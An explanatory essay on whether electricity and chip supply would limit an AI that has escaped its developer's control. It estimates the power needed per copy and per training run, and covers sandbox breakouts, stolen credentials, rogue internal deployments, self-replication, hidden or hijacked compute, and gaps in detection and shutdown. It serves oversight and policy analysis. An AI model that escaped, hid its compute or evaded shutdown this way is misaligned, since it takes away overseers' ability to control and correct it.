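# Electricity and computing hardware as limits on an escaped AI

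## What an escaped AI runs on, and the argument from physical limits

An escaped AI is an AI model that runs without authorisation on hardware its developer does not control. The case is still hypothetical, though researchers have worried about it for years and several incidents in 2026 brought it into the newspapers. One common reply is that physical limits would prevent an escaped AI from growing large in secret. AI models run on specialised chips that need electricity, and large amounts of both are scarce and hard to hide. On this view, an escaped AI might keep running on neglected computers on the internet, but growing large would take thousands of chips and enough electricity to power them.

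### Models, chips and FLOP

A trained model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and a copy works as well as the original. But the weights do nothing by themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI's replica as complete only if it has the weights, the application code and the runtime environment. For an AI agent, the application code is the program that passes instructions to the model and carries out the commands it returns. The runtime environment is the supporting software that the model and this program need on a given machine.

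An escaped copy that writes code or sends emails is doing inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. To build a more capable successor, it would have to carry out a training run, which is the computation that produces a new model or substantially changes an old one. Training runs for the largest models use a great many chips working together for weeks or months.

Researchers count the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware and training, lists models by this measure. One early entry, a University of Toronto model from 2011, took 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on hardware that drew about 390 watts. For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can do up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second for each watt, according to Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more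 energy-efficient each year*. At the chip's rated 700 watts that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a single H100 at its theoretical peak would get through the whole of the 2011 run in about 40 seconds. (Real workloads fall short of the peak.)

Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware that performs like one Nvidia H100 chip. Analysts still use the unit even though the H100 has lost much of its commercial importance. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that Epoch AI's count of the world's AI hardware passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, when the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.

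### From chips to kilowatts

Watts measure how fast a device uses energy. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. An electric kettle draws 2 or 3 kW, but only for a few minutes, and a household's average draw over a day is much less than its peak. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed 300 MW, equivalent to the draw of up to 250,000 households. That works out at 1.2 kW per household.

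A working H100 uses about as much power as one of those households. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, put a server with eight H100s through several training runs and a stress test at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server never drew more than about 8.4 kW, though the manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kW. That is 1.05 kW measured and 1.28 kW rated per chip, including the chip's share of processors, memory and fans but not the building's cooling. The server drew less for lighter work, with a median of 4.7 kW when training a small image classifier and 7.9 kW when training a language model. The researchers did not measure inference, which an escaped AI would mostly be doing, so their figures are a guide to what heavily used chips draw, not to what every copy of the AI would draw at every moment.

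Cooling also uses power. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the power draw of a whole site by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and the network, then by about 1.14 for cooling and other losses at a specialised AI facility. This gives a little over 1.4 kW for each H100. Epoch AI estimates that data centres full of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems draw 2.44 times as much power at peak as their chips alone, compared with about 2.07 times in the older formula.

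A reasonable estimate for a busy H100, including its share of server and cooling power, is therefore 1 to 1.4 kW, and 1 kW is close enough for rough calculations. A thousand chips then draw about 1 MW. Rounding down makes an escaped AI look slightly easier to hide than it would be, which is the safer error. It also partly allows for newer chips, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt rose by about a third each year.

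| H100 chips | Power at 1 kW per chip | Households with the same average draw |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 8 kW | about 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | about 800 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | about 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | about 80,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power at the same time. That is close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

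### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News reports in 2026 used "rogue AI" and "escape" for different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means leaving the sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests an agent. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models did both, leaving a sandbox and using stolen credentials to enter the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

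Neither kind of event by itself produces an escaped AI. Developers usually keep a model's weights on inference servers, separate from the machines that run the agent's commands. An agent outside its sandbox can act on distant computers while all its decisions still come from chips that the developer owns and can switch off. The same is true if the agent's program copies itself elsewhere and calls the developer's servers with stolen credentials. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses "escape" to mean escape from testing.

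In a full escape, the model runs on hardware outside the developer's control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the Associated Press how an AI might arrange this through a cloud computing company. He said that whoever was paying the bill might not know the AI was there, and said of the developer, "They can't unplug you." Sourbut classes full escape as hypothetical but perhaps near. Parts of it already work in the laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that publicly available models have hacked into other machines and copied themselves onto them.

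Sourbut also treats insider infiltration as hypothetical. The form most relevant to computing hardware is an internal "rogue deployment", Redwood Research's term in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, in which copies of a model run without authorisation on the developer's own servers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses a study by the AI evaluator METR, suggests that a model might start one just to complete a task, because developers train models to solve the problem in front of them very aggressively, by whatever means they can find, including using extra computing capacity.

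Some experts object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents in the summer's incidents did what their training had taught them to do and that the sandboxes were badly secured. He may well be right about where the blame lies, but that makes little difference to the physical limits, because a copy needs the same chips and electricity whatever caused it to start running.

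### Four routes to compute

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing capacity. An AI without permission to use any could get it in four ways.

- A purpose-built hidden site. The AI, presumably working through front companies or human helpers, acquires chips, a building and a power supply, and keeps the purpose of the place secret.
- Rented or stolen data-centre capacity. The AI pays a cloud company under a false identity, or hijacks the accounts or servers of a legitimate customer.
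- The developer's own servers. This is the internal rogue deployment. Strictly speaking nothing has escaped, but the AI gains unauthorised computation all the same, and it might use it to prepare a way out.
- Many small devices. The AI spreads across personal computers and similar machines, much as a computer worm does.

Only the hidden site requires new chips and a new source of power. On the other routes, the AI runs on hardware that somebody else has already bought and connected, so the use of that hardware changes but the grid may gain no new customer.

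### The argument in five premises

Any AI depends on a great deal of human work. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people run the power plants, and that the grid has countless parts which break and need replacing. The essay concludes that an AI which killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself. The argument about secret growth is narrower. It assumes that people are still there, running the grid and the chip factories, and asks whether an AI could draw on enough of what they produce without their stopping it. Its premises are:

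1. Serious harm needs large-scale computation.
2. An escaped AI cannot obtain that much new hardware and power in secret.
3. It cannot take over enough existing capacity instead.
4. Outsiders would notice a large operation.
5. Once they had noticed it, they could cut it off in time.

The argument needs premise 1 and at least one of two pairs, premises 2 and 3 or premises 4 and 5. Premises 2 and 3 are about supply, and if both hold, an AI cannot grow in secret even if premise 4 is false. Premises 4 and 5 are about detection and response, and if both hold, people would catch an AI that had found the hardware anyway. A pair works only if both its premises hold, because keeping an AI from buying new chips achieves little if it can easily get old ones, and detecting an AI achieves little if people cannot respond.

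If premise 1 is false, the argument fails even if the other four are true. If 50 chips were enough, they would draw about 50 kW, as much as 40 households, and no one would need to build or seize anything conspicuous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, raises this possibility for dangerous models whose weights have leaked or become public. If such a model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors, preventing people from running it might become effectively impossible. How much hardware is needed depends largely on the harm. Some harms would require very many copies working in parallel, or a training run for a stronger successor, while others might take only one capable copy and a single act. *The Closing Window* also acknowledges that some systems might copy themselves widely while remaining far from able to do large-scale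 damage.

If premise 2 fails, a hidden site could be built up over months or years. Such a site would be dangerous because it would serve only the AI, so nobody inside would have a reason to question what it was doing. At a hijacked data centre, by contrast, a paying customer may complain that a job runs slowly, or an accountant may query a bill. Protection from a hidden site would depend on people outside recognising that it was running an escaped AI.

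Premise 3 covers the remaining routes, which are rented or stolen capacity, the developer's servers, and small devices. If it is false, the scarcity of chips and power would no longer be an obstacle, because other people would already have obtained them. The AI might also need only a small share of the existing capacity. Epoch AI estimated 30 GW for the chips sold through 2025, and one thousandth of that is 30 MW, the average draw of about 25,000 households.

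"Noticing", in premise 4, requires someone to see that a site exists and is using power, and someone to realise that what runs there is unauthorised. Premise 5 applies only if both happen. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finding out which physical hardware a rogue AI is running on among the measures for an emergency shutdown. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control over AI has not kept pace with what AI can do.

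If premise 5 fails, outsiders are warned about the AI but can't stop it. The route the AI took matters a good deal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that shutting down an AI is technically fairly straightforward while it remains inside data centres, and much harder once it has spread across personal computers. Time matters too, because copies may multiply while officials work out what they have found and who has the authority to order a shutdown. Cutting the power stops a model from running but doesn't destroy its weights, which can be stored on a disk without electricity. *The Closing Window* says that even when only a limited group has received a dangerous model's weights, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further.

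## How much hardware and electricity an escaped AI would need

Running copies of an AI and training its successor need very different amounts of hardware, so it is best to test premise 1, that serious harm needs large-scale computation, separately for each.

### Fitting one copy into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, the chips have to hold its weights in their own memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the bytes that each one takes up. Developers often round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, to save space. A model with one trillion parameters then needs:

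1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes (GB)

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the hardware and electricity needed to run Kimi K2.6, which in May 2026 was the most capable model with publicly downloadable weights on Epoch AI's index. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB. Kimi K2.6 fits on one such server, which draws about 10 kW including cooling.

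That leaves 140 GB for working memory. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each conversation or task it keeps a store of intermediate results about the tokens it has read so far. Epoch AI calculates that this store, the KV cache, takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of Kimi K2.6's text. By memory alone, then, the server has room for about 500 tasks of that length, or about 30 tasks of 128,000 tokens. (It may not have the speed to keep them all moving.)

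Some downloadable models are larger. Nvidia lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, they need 800 GB and 1,400 GB of memory, or two and three H100 servers. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so outsiders cannot calculate their memory needs with confidence. Even a model with ten trillion parameters would need 5,000 GB, which would barely fit on eight servers and fit comfortably on about ten. Ten servers would draw around 100 kW, the average draw of 80 households.

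### From one copy to 100,000

Running a second copy takes far less hardware and electricity than running the first. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, which is slow compared with the calculation itself. But one read can serve every task on the server at once, so a thousand copies don't need a thousand sets of weights. Here, a copy means one continuously running session of the model, which is how *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent. Because it runs around the clock, a copy works as many hours in a week as 4.2 full-time employees.

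The number of copies a machine can run depends heavily on how much text each copy has to keep in context. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 tokens per second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The estimate comes from a mathematical model of the hardware that Epoch AI fitted to 111 measured runs. At 35 tokens per second for each copy, roughly the slowest speed that human users find acceptable, one rack could run about 11,000 copies. With 128,000 tokens of input, Epoch AI's worldwide totals imply only about 10,000 tokens per second per rack, enough for about 300 copies.

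Agents fall somewhere between those two cases. They accumulate long histories, but a server can keep the KV cache between steps to avoid rereading everything. Epoch AI's calculation leaves out this reuse, but the benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) includes it. The testers replay recorded coding sessions of up to 200 steps, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and add simultaneous agents until the system becomes too slow. Nvidia reports that, in this test, systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second supported 1.4 agents per H200 chip (a successor to the H100 with more memory) and 57.5 per newer GB300 chip. Artificial Analysis lists its slowest test speed as 20 tokens per second, so these counts may be for slightly slower agents than Nvidia says.

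The same results give 2,600 agents per megawatt on the H200 and 61,400 on the GB300. According to Artificial Analysis, these figures include power for the AI chips and their memory but not for the other processors, the network or the cooling. Adding those with Epoch AI's ratios of 2.07 and 2.44 gives a total of roughly 1.1 kW per H200 and 2.3 kW per GB300.

| Copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 chips | Site power | GB300 chips | Site power |
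|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (one server) | 9 kW | 3 | 7 kW |
| 1,000 | about 710 | 0.8 MW | about 18 | 0.04 MW |
| 100,000 | about 71,000 | 80 MW | about 1,700 | 4 MW |

Memory determines the figures in the first row, and chip speed determines the others. The GB300 figures assume full racks of 72 linked chips, so 18 chips on their own would probably do a little worse than the table shows. A full rack could run about 4,100 copies using roughly 165 kW.

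The table probably understates the H200's efficiency. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that the H200 may have more room to improve. In a different benchmark, Nvidia puts the GB300's advantage in work per megawatt on this model at up to 15 times, which would bring the 80 MW down to about 60. The gap is still very large, and it widens with model size, to roughly 80 times for Kimi K3. An escaped AI that had to use whatever chips it could find might therefore need many times more electricity than one with the latest racks.

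The table also describes a model that needs little hardware. Two of Li and Bye's estimates for the chips that manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027 give a rough idea of what a stronger one would need. Those chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. With today's most capable models, they could supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. At 4.2 employees per copy, that is 33 to 167 million copies, so a copy of a top model needs something like 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On GB300 chips, 1,000 copies of a top model would draw 0.5 to 2.3 MW, and 100,000 would draw 45 to 230 MW.

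These estimates are rough, especially for top models, whose developers publish so little, but they are good enough to distinguish small deployments from large ones. One copy of almost any model needs between a few kilowatts and perhaps 100 kW. A thousand copies, which would work as many hours as 4,200 employees, could take up anything from part of one modern rack to a small data centre, depending on the model and the chips. A hundred thousand copies of a top model need a large data centre even with the best hardware on sale.

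### Training a successor

For a training run, the number of chips is the total FLOP divided by what one chip gets through in the time available. Chips in a real run spend part of that time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about 40% of its theoretical peak. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

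10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The chips draw 1 to 1.4 kW each, or roughly 30 to 40 MW in total. This requirement is proportional to the size of the run.

| Size of run | H100s for 100 days | Power | H100s for one year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3–0.4 MW | 80 | about 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3–4 MW | 790 | about 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 30–40 MW | 7,900 | 8–11 MW |
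| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290–410 MW | 79,000 | 80–110 MW |

An AI could use fewer chips by taking longer, with the same total energy. But with 1,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost eight years, and long before it finished, the developers whose models the AI hoped to overtake would have built better ones. The table also leaves out failed runs and the many smaller experiments that come before a large run.

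A very large site could be used either to train a model or to run copies of one. The 29,000 chips in the example, if they were H200s, could instead run about 40,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. An escaped AI with a fixed stock of chips would have to choose between running more copies now and training a better model for later.

### How fast the requirements are falling

All these figures are for late 2026, and they are falling. Some recent evidence on training comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before further training in particular skills. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, summarises the article as saying that Anthropic's frontier models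 mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computation and that many used considerably less. According to the post, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining.

On that reading, 30 to 40 MW for 100 days would be enough to train most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Vladimir_Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that the reading is slightly too strong. Anthropic's statement covers most of those models, including some that advanced the frontier, but the very largest could have used more compute. Nesov guesses that one of them used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 87,000 H100s for 100 days. Nesov also thinks that training methods have since become about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer starting today could match that model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

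The people in this exchange worried about secret projects run by humans, and about international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. The same calculation applies to an escaped AI, but it would also need to know the efficient methods, many of which are trade secrets. An AI that had worked as a researcher inside a leading company might well know them, while one running from downloaded weights might have to rediscover them.

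Running costs have fallen even faster, at least as measured by price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at about 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold.

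Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 24.5-fold fall per year on one set of mathematics problems but only a 3.23-fold fall on another. It also cites a second study, in which the rate ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance.

However, prices can fall without any reduction in the hardware or electricity an escaped AI would need. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall in price is a shrinking profit margin. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr points out that AI companies have been using investors' money to sell at a loss.

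A more basic problem with applying the 13-fold figure to an escaped AI is that much of the fall comes from new, smaller models that do as well as old, large ones. The escaped weights stay the same size. To benefit, the AI would have to train, steal or download a smaller model, and an AI with goals of its own might not want to hand its work to a different model. Without switching, it gains only from better chips and better software for running them, and those gains are smaller. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of raw capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

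If 100,000 copies of a top model use 100 MW, near the middle of the range above, a projection two years ahead to December 2028 shows how much the assumption matters.

- If electricity use falls as fast as the average price, 13-fold a year, the same work takes 100 ÷ 169, or about 0.6 MW. That is the average draw of 500 households.
- If it falls 4.7-fold a year, the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for older levels of performance, the answer is about 4.5 MW.
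- If the AI keeps its original weights and gains only from raw performance per watt, which has been rising by about a third each year, it still needs about 56 MW.

The last figure is probably too high, because new systems can improve much faster at running agents than their raw performance suggests. Nvidia reports that its next system, Vera Rubin, does up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300 on one agent benchmark, although this is the company's own preview result at a single, fairly fast speed. The first figure is probably too low, for the reasons already given about prices. For an AI that is willing to change models and can get new chips, 1 to 20 MW seems a fair guess. An AI stuck with its old weights on old chips would lose most of the saving.

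An AI that escapes later will need less hardware and electricity to reach a given capability. A capability that takes a large data centre today may take a single room in a few years, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. But the frontier also advances, and if an escaped AI must outperform the defenders' best AI to be dangerous, its requirements may not fall at all, because the defenders get cheaper computation too.

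### The dispute over how much is dangerous

Estimates of how much computation would be dangerous vary widely. One estimate, from an online debate about escaped AI, is that a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans) would need about 20 MW. The estimate assumes that computers are 1,000 times less energy-efficient than the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, so an AI equal to a human would need 20 kW. Superintelligence would need at least 1,000 times more, on the grounds that scores on most benchmarks rise only with the logarithm of computation, so each equal gain in score multiplies the computation required. The conclusion is that such an AI could not survive on stolen computers and stolen money.

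The measurements above can be used to check the 20 kW estimate. One copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 40 watts of site power on GB300 chips, or 800 watts on H200s, when it shares the machines with many other copies. A copy of a top model would use perhaps 450 watts to 2.3 kW on GB300s. These agents aren't equal to a person in every respect, but they do a good deal of skilled work on far less than 20 kW each. The estimate is closer to the power needed to start the first copy, because that requires a whole server however little the copy does.

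The further factor of 1,000 is much harder to check, and I would put little weight on it.

The logarithmic pattern describes what happens when developers add computation and change nothing else. Better methods can reach the same score with less computation, as the fall in prices shows. No one knows which benchmark score would correspond to superintelligence, or whether the extra computation would go mostly into training, which happens once, or into every hour of running the trained model. The required increase in computation could be a factor of 10 or 100,000.

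If the 20 MW estimate is right, a superintelligence would need 20,000 H100s, so it couldn't run on a handful of hijacked office computers. But 20 MW is less than a thousandth of the 30 GW needed to power all the AI chips sold through 2025, so the estimate doesn't rule out a superintelligence that has taken over a small part of the world's existing data centres.

The opposing view is that an AI needs only a few ordinary servers to be a serious problem. Its supporters imagine an agent of roughly human ability that buys or rents chips, hides its tracks and runs in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so that finding one doesn't expose the rest. Their example is a model with ten trillion parameters, spread over eight to twelve servers, or even twenty, with eight H100s each. The servers have to exchange about 32 kilobytes per token, so an ordinary data-centre connection carrying one gigabyte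 per second could handle about 30,000 tokens per second at most, and perhaps half that in practice. The lower rate is enough for 500 copies generating 30 tokens per second each, before counting the text that each copy has to read.

The hardware estimate is reasonably sound, with the network as the tightest constraint, but it supports only a limited claim. Even people who think escaped AI agents would be hard to shut down completely don't generally say that the agents could compete with companies that own far more chips, or that copying themselves would alone let them take over. They expect that very serious damage would require further capabilities or many more resources.

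Much of the disagreement arises because the 20 MW estimate is for an AI that outthinks humanity, while the few-servers estimate is for one that people can't get rid of. Both could be roughly right, since an AI might survive for years on 100 kW without ever being able to defeat the companies and governments looking for it.

### Harms that need scale and harms that don't

A single intrusion needs very little computation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws to attack by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1,000 buys 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, slightly less than one household uses in a year. Each attack presumably used much less, since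 the price also had to cover chips, staff and everything else.

Once an attack works, a person or an AI still has to use it against a target worth attacking, and the damage depends on what that target controls. These remaining steps require skill, access and luck more than electricity. The same is true of stealing a valuable file or sending one well-aimed false message to a person with authority, so premise 1 is false for harms of this kind.

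Training a successor from scratch is the clearest case in which an escaped AI would need a lot of hardware and electricity. Matching this year's frontier would take something like 10²⁶ FLOP, or tens of megawatts for months, and an AI that wanted to overtake the developers would also have to keep up with their next models. Research needs scale too. Many copies of the AI can read papers and write code in parallel, but testing their ideas takes chips that could otherwise run more copies. Replacing a large part of the human workforce, or running millions of conversations at once to sway public opinion, would also require hardware in proportion to the work.

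Some harms fall between these extremes, because they get worse with every added copy but have no obvious minimum number of copies. In fraud, a single copy could cheat a few people, and 1,000 copies could work on thousands of victims around the clock. Those 1,000 copies could run on as little as 40 kW with new chips and a model that needs little computing power. More copies could also search more software for flaws to use in hacking. For these harms, a shortage of chips limits how much damage an escaped AI does in a day but doesn't prevent it.

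An AI running a small operation can also expand it. The Firefox attacks cost about as much as a laptop, and an AI could use similar attacks to steal money for renting chips, or to break into machines that already have chips and power.

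## Whether new chips and new power could be obtained in secret

Premise 2 is about the purpose-built hidden site, which needs new chips and new power. Such a site is secret if outsiders don't know it exists, or if they know about the building but not its purpose. Hiding the purpose is much cheaper than hiding the building, and for a large site it may be the only option.

### From lithography machine to server

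Lithography machines use light to print the circuit patterns of AI chips on discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI hardware, describes two more bottlenecks later in the supply chain.

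A few companies dominate the supply of two things AI chips need, fast memory and packaging. The memory holds a model's weights. The standard kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that no alternative comes close in scale or in the share of units that work. Many more companies handle the chips after packaging. Server makers such as Super Micro build the finished units into servers and sell them to cloud companies, resellers and ordinary businesses in many countries.

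A secret chip factory would face all of these bottlenecks. It would need EUV machines from a supplier that knows all its customers, and HBM from either one of three companies or a second secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex to build unnoticed. China's experience supports this conclusion. Its chipmakers have state support and no need to hide, and they can probably make processors in quite large quantities, yet a shortage of HBM seems to limit how many AI chips they can finish.

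This could change if dangerous AI came to need far fewer or simpler chips, since a factory for those could be smaller. But the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the computing site it supplied, so Koopmanschap and Barten think the computing site would become hard to find first. For now, an escaped AI can get new chips only from the same few producers as everyone else.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip designed with Google, which together equalled 2 million H100s. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need half a percent of that quarter's shipments. Supply is still tight enough that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines whether making chips for China would leave fewer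 for American customers, so an unknown buyer might wait behind established ones for a large order, but might not for a small one.

### From land to first power

The developer of a big data centre buys or leases land, applies for zoning approval and building and environmental permits, and asks the local utility for a connection. The utility treats the project as a large load, a customer big enough to need its own study or agreement before being connected. In the study, engineers model whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra demand when the grid is most strained, and what the utility would have to build if they couldn't. Projects waiting to go through this process form the interconnection queue. After the study, the developer signs a connection agreement, then waits for any upgrades to be finished before receiving power.

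Texas has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. By mid-2026, large users had asked to connect more than 438 GW, about five times the grid's record demand at the time (ERCOT, 2026). Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centres. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) gives a higher total for August. Many of these projects may never be built, and Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* notes that only a small fraction have received power.

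ERCOT used to study each project separately but now studies them in batches. According to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), a project may receive all or part of the capacity it asked for, or have to wait for a later batch. A legal guide on Mondaq says the proposed rules for the first batch require applicants to have a lease or deed for the site, a signed agreement and financial security. The study was to allocate capacity for 2028 to 2032.

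Then, on 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue and halted approvals until it was complete. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of 200 GW (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Owners who don't disclose their identity and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), and the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data-centre permits again by 18 November (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). A developer who applied now would have to wait for a later batch, and even 2028 would be an optimistic date for first power.

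Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, belongs to PJM, a grid that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. Data centres of 50 MW or more wait an average of about seven years there for a grid connection, according to figures from the property company JLL reported by CoStar. The average is about five years in Atlanta and Chicago, and at least four across the largest American markets. Reuters' *Wait time to connect to the Virginia power grid climbs* (2026) reports that Google's head of data-centre energy said in March 2026 that the wait in Virginia had reached 10 years. Loudoun County, at the centre of this market, voted in September to pause new data-centre applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

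These waits are for large sites. The Virginia utility Dominion warned in 2024 that connections could take up to seven years, but the longer wait applied only to sites above 100 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups*.

Equipment also takes time to obtain, though usually less than a grid connection. *Electrical Contractor* reports that most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large power transformers, which step the grid's high voltage down for the site, and that generators also have significant lead times. *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?*, a blog post from the recruitment firm Spencer Ogden, puts construction of the building at 18 to 24 months. The site also needs a cooling system, because almost all the electricity that goes into the chips becomes heat. Removing about 100 MW of heat around the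 clock from a 100 MW site takes rows of fans or cooling towers and sometimes a lot of water.

Delaying a data center costs little compared with its chips. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate from the research firm BNEF that the audit could cost the affected projects up to $15 billion. Spread over 49.8 GW, that is about $300,000 per megawatt, or $30 million for a 100 MW site. The chips for such a site would cost roughly $2.5 billion. A rich applicant can therefore afford the delay, but in most cases can't pay to avoid it.

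### Three hypothetical sites

How much of this applies to an escaped AI depends on the size of the site. The table compares three sites, assuming 1 kW and $25,000 per H100. The price matches two consignments in *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling. The rows on copies and training runs are based on the earlier estimates of power use.

| | 100 MW | 10 MW | 0.5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
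| H100 chips | 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Cost of those chips | $2.5 billion | $250 million | $12.5 million |
| Training run on H100s | about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year | about 10²⁴ FLOP in two to three months |
| Copies of a top model, if the chips are GB300s | 40,000–220,000 | 4,000–22,000 | 200–1,100 |

Nobody could build a 100 MW data center without many people knowing about it. The seller of the land signs a deed. Local officials consider the zoning, often in public. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* describes hearings at which residents argue about water, noise, the look of the buildings and who should pay for grid upgrades. Utility engineers study the load, a company officer signs the connection agreement and posts financial security, and building and electrical inspectors visit during construction. In Texas the company would also have to disclose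 who owns it.

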